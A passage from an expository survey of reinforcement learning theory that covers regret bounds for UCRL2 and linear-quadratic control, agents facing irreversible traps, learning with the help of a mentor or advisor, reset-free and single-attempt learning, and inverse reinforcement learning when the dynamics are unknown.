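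$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ \tilde r(s,a) + \max_{\tilde p} \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s')\,u_i(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the highest plausible reward. To find the best plausible $\tilde p$, the planner moves as much probability as the condition allows from the least valuable states to the most valuable one.

The allowance is large. Suppose an agent in the river has taken 10,000 steps, including 1,000 upstream strokes from the second place, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The planner can still assign a 52% chance to the next such stroke taking the agent straight to the top, because UCRL2 isn't given the fact that a stroke moves the agent by at most one place. This optimism leads the agent through long stretches without reward. The planner assigns a high value to a state that the agent has little data on, which raises the value of every state from which the agent might reach it.

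The agent then follows this plan until the phase ends. That happens when the agent is about to take an action that it has already taken in the same state as many times in this phase as in all earlier phases together. So, apart from first tries, the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state at most doubles within a phase. There are at most $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$ phases, or about 230 in a million steps on the river. Infrequent changes of plan let the agent complete long trips. They also matter in the proof, where each new phase may add up to $D$ to the regret.

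### How much UCRL2 can lose

With high probability, the set contains the true environment. When it does, the optimistic plan's predicted average reward is at least $\rho^*$, apart from a small numerical error, so the agent loses at most the amount by which that prediction was too high.

After $N$ tries of an action, its estimated transition probabilities may be off by about $\sqrt{S/N}$ in total. The cost of this error depends on how much better it can be to start in one state than in another, which is at most $D$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. From the worse state, the agent could travel to the better one in $D$ steps on average and miss at most 1 per step. Each use of the action therefore costs at most about $D\sqrt{S/N}$. Over $T$ steps spread across $SA$ combinations of state and action, the terms $1/\sqrt{N}$ add up to about $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$.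 The exact theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

As in a bandit, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but the constants in the bound are large. On the six-place river with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound stays above the greatest possible loss, 1 per step, for nearly 500 million steps. Epsilon-greedy takes only slightly longer than that to first reach the top. The guarantee compares better with epsilon-greedy on longer rivers. With 20 places, the bound falls below 1 per step after about $10^{11}$ steps, while epsilon-greedy takes about $10^{33}$ to reach the top once.

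Jaksch and colleagues also proved a limit for every algorithm. For any numbers of states and actions of at least 10, any diameter $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and any $T \ge DSA$, some environment forces an expected regret of at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

The worst-case regret in a bandit with $K$ options is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. For an MDP, the lower bound on worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. The $SA$ combinations of state and action replace the $K$ options, and the extra factor $\sqrt{D}$ reflects the time it can take to move between states. UCRL2's guarantee is higher than this lower bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$.

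These are worst-case figures. If the best policy's average reward exceeds the next best policy's by $g$, UCRL2's expected regret eventually grows only as $D^2S^2A\log(T)/g$. If a live environment changes $\ell - 1$ times and its diameter never exceeds $D$, restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule keeps regret at order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt{A}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Better bounds since 2010

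Researchers took more than a decade to close the gap of $\sqrt{DS}$ with a computationally practical algorithm. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) narrowed this gap by giving UCRL2 tighter confidence sets, which reduced its regret to order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of possible next states for any one action. In the river example, $\Gamma$ is 3, however long the river is.

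Another improvement replaces the diameter with the bias span, $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$. This is the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states when the agent acts optimally. The bias span never exceeds $D$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it can be far smaller. Suppose a robot works in a building with an empty storeroom. The storeroom's door lets the robot out at any time but lets it in only one step in a thousand on average. The diameter is then at least about 1,000, because getting into the storeroom takes that long. But a robot that starts there loses only about one step's reward, so the storeroom hardly affects the bias span.

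The lower bound on regret in terms of the bias span is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)SAT}$. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, presented the first algorithm that matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, in a practical amount of computing time and without knowing the span in advance. However, the guarantee reaches the optimal rate only after a burn-in period of about $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, which is about $10^{49}$ for the six-place river with the span set to its upper limit of 16.

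Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, cut the burn-in to about $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2S^3A$ steps, or $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)S^3A$ if the learner knows the span beforehand. On the same river, these come to about 110,000 and 7,000 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that part of this gap is unavoidable, since no algorithm can keep the extra terms in its regret below order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2SA$ without prior knowledge of the span.

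Their algorithm also does better in predictable environments. If every action always has the same result in a given state, the algorithm's regret hardly grows with time, because trying each action once in a state reveals everything about it there. In a small state space, most of the long-run regret from unknown dynamics therefore comes from randomness, which forces the agent to repeat its experiments.

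Other recent work aims only to learn a good policy and ignores the reward lost while learning. Most guarantees for this goal assumed either a simulator or that the agent would visit every state under any policy. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, proved the first finite-sample guarantees for a single unbroken stream of experience without either assumption. The agent must still be able to travel between all states, except those it would eventually leave for good under every policy. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the number of steps their better method needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as with a simulator.

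### A system with nothing to learn except its dynamics

In all these results, the agent may have to learn the rewards as well as the dynamics. In linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering model, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. The learner knows the cost exactly, so any regret comes from not knowing the dynamics.

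In one dimension, let $x_t$ be the number of degrees by which a room differs from its target temperature, and $u_t$ the heating (or, if negative, cooling) that a controller applies. Then

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = x_t^2 + u_t^2,$$

where $a$ describes how much of a deviation persists, $b$ is the strength of the equipment, and $w_t$ is noise such as draughts. If the controller knows $a$ and $b$, it can calculate the best rule in advance. The rule is $u = kx$, with

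$$k = -\frac{abp}{1+b^2p}, \qquad p = 1 + \frac{a^2p}{1+b^2p}.$$

For $a = b = 1$, this gives $p = 1.618$ and $k = -0.618$, so the controller applies 0.618 units of cooling for every degree above the target. The same method works in any number of dimensions, as *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* (2019) explains. A controller that can do this calculation has nothing to learn, and its remaining costs come from unavoidable noise.

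### How good control hides the dynamics

Suppose now that the controller doesn't know $a$ and $b$ but happens to use the best rule, $u = -0.618x$. The temperature then follows

$$x_{t+1} = (a + bk)\,x_t + w_t = 0.382\,x_t + w_t .$$

However long it runs, the controller learns only the sum $a + bk$, because its control is always the same multiple of the temperature. This gives it one equation for two unknowns. A room with $a = 0.691$ and $b = 0.5$ would give the same 0.382 and the same kind of data, but the best rule there is $u = -0.382x$, which costs about 6% less than the controller's current rule. The shopkeeper who charged 4 had a similar problem.

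Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, built their lower bound on this ambiguity. For any system $(a, b)$ whose best rule is $k$, a controller that follows that rule can't distinguish the real system from any alternative of the form $(a - k\Delta,\, b + \Delta)$. Most of these alternatives call for a different rule. To exclude them, the controller has to depart from the rule it currently estimates to be best.

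It can do this by adding a little random noise of variance $v$ to each control. Since it knows what noise it added, it can see how the temperature responds and work out $b$. The noise raises the cost by an amount proportional to $v$ at every step, or $vT$ in total. After $t$ steps, the squared error in the estimates is about $1/(vt)$. The loss from using a slightly wrong rule is proportional to this squared error, so it adds up to about $1/v$ over the whole period, apart from a logarithm. More noise raises the first cost and lowers the second, and the sum

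$$vT + \frac{1}{v}$$

is smallest when $v = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no method can improve on the order $\sqrt{T}$ when both $a$ and $b$ are unknown. With many temperatures and controls, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, where $d_u$ is the number of controls and $d_x$ the number of state variables. Doubling the number of controls thus doubles the regret, since the controller has to test each of them.

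### When half the dynamics are known

If $b$ is known, the ambiguity disappears, because the controller can estimate $a + bk$ from the data and subtract $bk$ to get $a$. It needs no deliberate experiments, since draughts vary the temperature enough. The squared error and the loss per step both fall as $1/t$, so the total loss is roughly $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which grows as the logarithm of $T$.

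Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, prove this for systems of any dimension, with expected regret of order $\log^2 T$. The second logarithm comes from their bound on how far the noise can push the state. After a warm-up, their algorithm works in phases, each four times as long as the one before, and recalculates the rule at the start of each. They assume that the learner knows the cost function, knows bounds on the size of the unknown quantities and on the best achievable cost, and starts with a controller that keeps the system stable, even if inefficiently. The noise must be Gaussian, independent from step to step and present in every state variable.

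The same rate is possible if the controller knows $a$ but not $b$, provided the best rule uses every control more than negligibly. In one dimension, this means that $k$ is not close to zero. If $k$ is zero, $a + bk$ equals $a$, so ordinary operation provides no information about $b$.

Cassel and colleagues show that this condition is necessary. In their example, the learner knows that $a = 1/\sqrt5$ but not whether $b$ is slightly positive or slightly negative ($\pm 0.016$ for a million steps). The best control is tiny, but its direction depends on the sign of $b$. A learner that uses strong controls to find the sign adds to its regret, and one that doesn't will often push the wrong way. Either way, the expected regret is at least $\sigma^2\sqrt{T}/3100 - 4\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This bound is positive only after about 150 million steps, so it describes how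 regret grows in the long run but is of little use for shorter periods.

The last two columns below compare these growth rates with all constants left out.

| What the controller knows | Growth of regret | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | none | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ only | $\log^2 T$ | 191 | 763 |
| $a$ only, best $k$ clearly not zero | $\log^2 T$ | 191 | 763 |
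| $a$ only, best $k$ close to zero | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Neither | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A controller can also receive outside knowledge during operation. *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems* (Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder, 2022) shows that a controller can keep its regret to a power of $\log T$ even when both parts of the dynamics are unknown, if it occasionally receives a hint.

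Random noise is the best possible method here, up to constants and logarithms, even though it fails badly in the river. In a linear system, the same $a$ and $b$ apply at every temperature, so the controller can learn about them wherever it is, while the river's agent can learn about the top only by going there. Unknown dynamics therefore make the problem much harder when different states follow different rules and the important ones are far away.

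Even the simple linear case depends on the stable starting controller. If $a$ is 1.3 and the controller does nothing, a deviation of one degree grows to 190 degrees in 20 steps. If the sign of $b$ is not yet known, the controller could push the wrong way and make the deviation grow faster.

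## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Jaksch and colleagues' regret bound for UCRL2 grows with the environment's diameter. If the environment contains a trap, from which the agent can't get back to good outcomes, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. UCRL2's optimism also makes the agent more likely to enter a trap, because it sends the agent towards whatever it knows least about.

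Most theory assumes that there are no traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of doing this. Some results assume that the agent can always find its way back, and others reset it at the start of each episode. A less obvious way is to compare the agent only with the best policy from the state it is already in. By that measure, a car that has driven into a river incurs no further regret, since nothing it could do there would help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that algorithms designed for such measures eventually enter every trap they encounter if they cover a wide enough range of environments.

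### Two doors

An agent faces two doors, A and B. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every round forever, and the other leads to a room that gives a reward of 0 every round. Neither room has an exit. The good room is behind A in world 1 and behind B in world 2, and the two worlds look the same from outside the rooms.

Let $a$ be the probability that the agent goes through door A within $T$ rounds, and $b$ the probability that it goes through B. It may also stay outside and earn nothing, so $a + b \le 1$. These probabilities are the same in both worlds, because until the agent opens a door it has seen the same things in each. The best policy earns $T$, so the agent's expected regret is at least $(1-a)T$ in world 1 and at least $(1-b)T$ in world 2. The sum of the two is

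$$(1-a)T + (1-b)T = (2-a-b)\,T \ge T,$$

so in at least one world the expected regret is $T/2$ or more.

The proof covers every algorithm, including randomized ones. Over $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the agent loses at least 5,000 on average in one of the two worlds, while a bandit learner with two options can keep its worst-case regret to the order of $\sqrt{2T}$, or about 141. The agent at the doors learns which world it is in from its first step, but by then it can't change its choice of door.

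Staying in the hallway may be the best choice if it gives some reward. Suppose the reward is 0.6 per round. An agent that never opens a door then has a regret of $0.4T$ in either world. No other strategy has a lower worst-case regret, because each round in the hallway adds 0.8 to the total regret over the two worlds, and each round behind a door adds 1. The total is therefore at least $0.8T$, so the regret in at least one world is $0.4T$ or more. Caution reduces the loss here, but the loss still grows in proportion to time.

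### An agent that tries everything

One response is to lower the standard and require only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, regardless of its early losses. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that guaranteeing even this is dangerous.

They call a policy $\pi$ strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate,

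$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before time $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent in a trap easily meets this standard, since the best policy would do just as badly there.

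The theorem also assumes that nothing the agent does in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever (the "No Heaven" assumption). Under this assumption, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

Suppose a delivery robot has driven along the edge of a roof seven times and will never do so again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the eighth such drive, after which every reward is 1 forever. A computer could simulate this environment, and it fits the robot's experience perfectly. In it, an eighth drive would be worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot is now getting less than that, so if it never drives there again, it falls short of the optimum forever, which breaks the guarantee. A robot with the guarantee must therefore make an eighth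 drive. The same argument applies to the ninth, and to everything else the robot could repeatedly try.

If each drive has at least a 1% chance of ending in a fall, the robot's chance of surviving 500 drives is at most about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The robot can avoid an eventual fall only if it stops getting opportunities to drive there. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because they argue that an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself has lost much of its ability to act. They compare the agent's situation to that of a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen can be used for self-harm.

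"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of these cases. If someone puts a railing round the roof, the robot can no longer fall off, but it has lost very little. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the event can take to happen, so a robot could wear out first. But the three best-known agents with this kind of guarantee, including a version of Thompson sampling, try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

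The difficulty is that the guarantee covers every environment a computer could simulate, however far-fetched. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, which most people would think was the right choice, but he realised that he might be missing out on something wonderful.

An agent that plans over beliefs can make the same choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the change will never come, a 25% chance that it has come by the first step, and smaller and smaller chances for each later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action on the first step is worth 0.5875 on the scaled measure, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100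 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the change will never come. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so it never tries again. If the change comes at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on, a kind of permanent loss that a cautious agent has to risk.

### Starting from what is known to be safe

A designer who knows something about the dangers can build that knowledge in. The linear controllers of the previous section, for example, needed a starting rule that keeps the system stable. Other guarantees cover agents that learn safety limits they don't know at first. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), two of the closest results of this kind assume that the agent starts with a policy that stays within the limits by some margin, that it can observe how close it comes to them, and that someone resets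 it periodically.

An agent can also widen a safe region gradually, by taking only actions that will probably lead to states similar to those it has already seen. Suppose a robot carries a tray that spills if it tilts by more than 15 degrees, and the designer knows that each extra metre per second adds at most 10 degrees of tilt. At 1 metre per second the robot measures a tilt of 5 degrees, so it can safely go up to 2 metres per second. At that speed it measures 8 degrees, so it can go up to 2.7.

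This works only if the designer's figure of 10 degrees is right. It also can't get the robot past a range of unsafe speeds to safe ones beyond it. If the tray shakes violently at 3 metres per second but is steady at 5, the robot will never learn that 5 is safe. An agent can apply a similar rule to its movements by taking only actions that will probably let it return to where it was. But it then needs a reliable way to judge which actions those are, which is part of what it doesn't know.

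Kosoy argues that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, and that people already have it for any task they can do. But much of it is hard to write down. A surgeon may know that a certain cut is dangerous without being able to state a general rule, so it may be easier to let the agent ask the surgeon.

### Delegating a decision

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. The advisor then acts in the agent's place, and the agent sees both the action and its result.

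The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each consists of a possible set of dynamics and a possible policy for the advisor. Kosoy assumes two things about the advisor under every hypothesis:

- it never takes an action that enters a trap;
- in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability $\epsilon$.

At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether there is at least one hypothesis it still considers possible under which the advisor would never take that action. If there is, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor instead. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely, because otherwise one far-fetched possibility could keep it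 delegating forever. This carries a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

The agent delegates at the two doors because each hypothesis rules out a different one. The advisor walks through A, so the agent learns that it is in world 1. Delegating once reduces the regret from $T/2$ to zero.

Kosoy proves that total regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and that the number of delegations is typically of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead, and ignoring constants, it loses 1,000 units of reward and delegates 10 times. The agent can also end up performing much better than its advisor. In a bandit, where no option is a trap, an advisor that chooses at random meets both conditions, but an agent that always delegated to it would keep losing reward at the same rate.

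The constants are large, however. The bound on regret is proportional to the fourth root of

$$N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{\mathfrak{t}} + 1),$$

where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{\mathfrak{t}}$ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. Take two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{\mathfrak{t}} = 1$, and set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1. With two hypotheses, the bound falls below the greatest possible loss once the agent looks about 1,000 steps ahead. With ten hypotheses, this takes about 55 million steps. The theorem also covers only a finite number of states.

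### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) removes the restriction to finitely many states and allows an infinite list of possible worlds. Its pessimistic agent ranks the worlds by the probability it assigns them, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them.

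If the agent at the two doors believes equally in each world, both worlds stay in the set and every plan has a worst case of 0. The agent always defers to its mentor when this happens. Otherwise, it draws a random guess about the world and the mentor, and defers if the mentor would do better than the pessimistic plan under that guess by more than a random margin. If the agent were 96% sure of world 1, it would consider only that world and walk through door A, with a 4% risk of disaster. A designer who finds that risk too high can make the agent more pessimistic.

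In the long run, the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, it will never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent, but the event must belong to a class of limited complexity, and the agent's list of possible worlds must suit that class.

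This protection is useful because a mentor may avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. A person who has never mixed two particular cleaning products might not stop a robot from mixing them. Cohen and Hutter therefore rely on the mentor's own actions rather than on the mentor intervening in time.

However, nobody can compute the agent's beliefs exactly in such a general setting. The same is true of Mentee, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose in response to their own theorem. Mentee leaves all exploration to a mentor, and it defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. It outperformed both a weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents in a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent.

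### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell designed an agent that asks a mentor for help when its current situation is too different from those in which it has already asked. This avoids calculating beliefs over whole possible worlds. The agent never observes how risky an action is and learns only from the mentor's choices.

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ avoids catastrophe, and $\pi^m(s)$ the mentor's choice there. The main assumption, local generalization, is that

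$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

In other words, if the mentor chose an action in a similar situation $s'$, that action is almost as safe in $s$ as the mentor's own choice would be. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same treatment if they are otherwise alike.

This assumption alone isn't enough. If an agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that has never asked in a section can only guess. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent guesses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1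 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The mentor's policy must therefore belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough for an ordinary prediction algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent uses such an algorithm to guess what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the algorithm accurate. Before acting on a guess, it checks the earlier situations in which it asked because they were unfamiliar and the mentor took the action it is now considering. If the nearest of these is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, it asks again. The prediction algorithm limits the number of wrong guesses, and the distance check limits the added risk of each one to $L\varepsilon$. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the total added risk over a run approaches zero as the run's planned length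 increases.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with permanent mistakes. The 2025 paper shows that it can with essentially the same approach. Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches the good room and the agent ends up in the bad one, the agent's regret grows for the rest of the run.

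Suppose $n$ numbers describe each situation, and the run lasts $T$ steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ wrong guesses. Each shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most about $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, and ending up in a worse state can cost up to $T$ in reward. Multiplying the three gives

$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}} \times T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}} \times T = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

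The number of questions grows at the same rate, so both eventually become a negligible share of the total, though very slowly if $n$ is large.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | How much longer a run must be to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4 million times |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an unsolved problem. The agent starts with no data and has to learn about the whole range of situations by asking the mentor, so recorded examples could help a great deal. Because it learns only by copying, it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent can learn to do better than the mentor, but it needs a short list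 of possible worlds that includes the true one.

### When nobody resets the environment

An agent can also get stuck in a place it is physically able to leave. If a robot arm wedges a peg into a corner and has never learned to pull it out, the corner works much like a trap, even if the arm is capable of the movement. Experiments without resets mostly measure this kind of failure, and most evaluate the final policy without counting the reward lost during practice.

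Sharma and colleagues included a task in which a robot had to insert a peg into a hole. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 1.00, the maximum, with a reset after every attempt. When resets were roughly a thousand times rarer, it scored 0.00, and the best of the three methods designed for learning without resets scored 0.02. In the failed runs, the peg tended to get stuck around the box that contained the hole. In a simulated kitchen, none of the methods tested made any progress without frequent resets.

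Infrequent resets harm learning in two ways, which Sharma and colleagues distinguished using a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish. Both learned much less well as the time between resets rose from 1,000 steps to 200,000. For the cheetah, which only has to keep running, errors built up because its estimate of each state's value depended on its estimate for the next. Cutting this chain of estimates every 1,000 steps solved the cheetah's problem but didn't help the fish, which has to reach a target and then swim away from it before it can practise again.

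Frequent resets aren't always better, though. On the mug task, ordinary learning with frequent resets scored 0.80, less than any of the three methods designed for rare resets. When the test began from random positions, its score fell by 37%, while the scores of two of the other methods fell by 14% and 2%. An agent that has to find its own way back sees more of its environment, and on this task that experience taught it to cope with unfamiliar starting points.

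The environment can do some of the resetting itself. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) trained agents in a small grid world to find lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad, with a reward only for the finished salad. Agents that were reset at least every 200 steps solved 12% of the test tasks. Agents that were never reset solved none, and spent much of their time in corners or in areas with no ingredients.

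Co-Reyes and colleagues then made new ingredients appear at random places during training. Without any resets, success on the original, unchanging test tasks rose to 70%. Agents trained with both resets and random changes reached 95%. The changes kept putting agents in new situations, including useful ones they couldn't yet reach on purpose. Too much change made it hard to learn a plan. In another task, building an axe, a standard bonus for exploring unfamiliar states did not provide the same benefit as random changes. Homes and streets change by themselves far more than most simulators do, so tests in a static world may exaggerate how much the lack of resets would reduce a deployed agent's performance.

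### One attempt

Some tasks need doing only once, such as fetching an object from a collapsed building. Chen, Sharma and colleagues call this single-life reinforcement learning in *You Only Live Once* (2022). The agent starts with data from a related environment, then gets one uninterrupted attempt of up to 200,000 steps in a new one. In their tests, the new environment put a mug in an unfamiliar place, added wind that pushed a moving point off course, placed hurdles in front of a running cheetah, or required a kitchen robot to close two doors after practising with each separately.

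If the agent starts with the policy learned from the earlier experience and keeps training it during the attempt, it often fails because its value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states. If it overestimates the value of some of these states, it can drift among them for a very long time.

Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, gives the agent an extra reward for returning to states like those in the old data. A classifier learns to distinguish those states from the ones the agent is visiting now, and the reward is larger when the current state looks more like the old data. States that were rated highly in the earlier training count for more, so the extra reward also guides the agent towards the goal.

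| Task | Successes in 10, continued training | Successes in 10, QWALE | Average steps, continued training | Average steps, QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 7 | 9 | 123,700 | 44,400 |
| Wind | 1 | 8 | 198,100 | 61,000 |
| Hurdles | 5 | 10 | 128,900 | 74,300 |
| Kitchen | 6 | 8 | 112,500 | 79,900 |

Failed attempts count as 200,000 steps in these averages. With ten runs per method, the difference in the wind task is clear, but the difference in the kitchen task could easily be due to chance. Adding an exploration bonus to continued training did not produce more successes than continued training alone, and it produced fewer in the hurdles and kitchen tasks. These agents already had plenty of unfamiliar states to visit and needed an incentive to leave them.

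Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. They modified the cheetah so that it could, with difficulty, get back on its feet after flipping over. QWALE helps a lost agent by drawing it back towards familiar states, but this would not help a robot that had already fallen down a lift shaft.

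## Inferring a reward function when the environment is also unknown

The agents described so far either receive rewards or copy a mentor's choices. In inverse RL, the agent infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour. Most inverse RL methods assume that the agent knows the dynamics, so that it can tell whether the expert passed over an outcome because it was unappealing or because it was hard to reach.

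### The carrot and the treasure

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent at a crossroads, where four paths lead to different objects. An expert recommends the path to a carrot, but may prefer the treasure at the end of another path and recommend the carrot only because the treasure is very hard to reach.

Suppose the carrot is worth 1 and its path leads there 90% of the time. The treasure is worth $t$, and its path leads there with probability $q$. An expert who wants the highest expected reward will recommend the carrot as long as $qt \le 0.9$. The treasure could then be worth up to 9 if $q$ is 0.1, but at most 1 if $q$ is 0.9. The agent therefore can't infer a limit on $t$ from the recommendation without knowing $q$.

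Watching the expert for longer doesn't help, because an expert who always goes for the carrot never provides data on the treasure path. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) notes that demonstrations mostly show good actions in good states, so they often aren't enough for an accurate model of the dynamics.

Herman and colleagues therefore estimate rewards and dynamics together, searching for the combination that makes the demonstrations most probable. An expert's choices can then provide evidence even about transitions that nobody observed. If someone in a hurry keeps walking around a shortcut, the shortcut is probably blocked. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) avoided modelling the dynamics and worked directly from recorded behaviour,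 for example in blackjack. Their algorithms outperformed most of the other methods they tested, even though those methods were given the dynamics. Both approaches need the designer to describe each situation with suitable features, and neither lets the agent try the treasure path.

### The feasible reward set

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the agent knows the dynamics. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. So the agent can only aim to find the feasible reward set, which is the set of all reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal.

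A formula generates the whole set. In the form that Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use, it is

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s\},$$

where $h$ is the step within an episode and $P$ is the dynamics. $V$ can be any table of values for the states, and $A$ any table of non-negative numbers. $A$ is the amount by which an action falls short of the expert's choice.

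Suppose walking earns nothing at the crossroads. For the carrot path, the formula gives $0 = V(\text{start}) - 0.9$, so the start is worth 0.9. For the treasure path, it gives $0 = 0.9 - qt - A$. Since $A$ can't be negative, $qt$ can be at most 0.9, which is the same condition as before. The expert's behaviour determines which actions have the $A$ term, but the agent needs the dynamics to calculate the rest.

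The definition assumes that the expert knows the dynamics too. Herman and colleagues note that experts act on their beliefs about the environment, which may be wrong. Suppose the treasure path has become easy, with $q = 0.9$, but the expert still thinks that $q$ is 0.1. An agent that explores the path will conclude that the treasure is worth at most 1, although the expert's recommendation is compatible with any value up to 9, so learning the true dynamics makes the agent's inference worse. Herman and colleagues' method allows for this by estimating the expert's beliefs separately from the real dynamics.

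### Two sources of error

An agent in an unknown environment has only an estimate $\hat P$ of the dynamics and an estimate $\hat\pi^E$ of the expert's policy $\pi^E$. If it puts these into the formula with the same $V$ and $A$, it gets a slightly wrong reward function $\hat r$. Lindner and colleagues bound the error by

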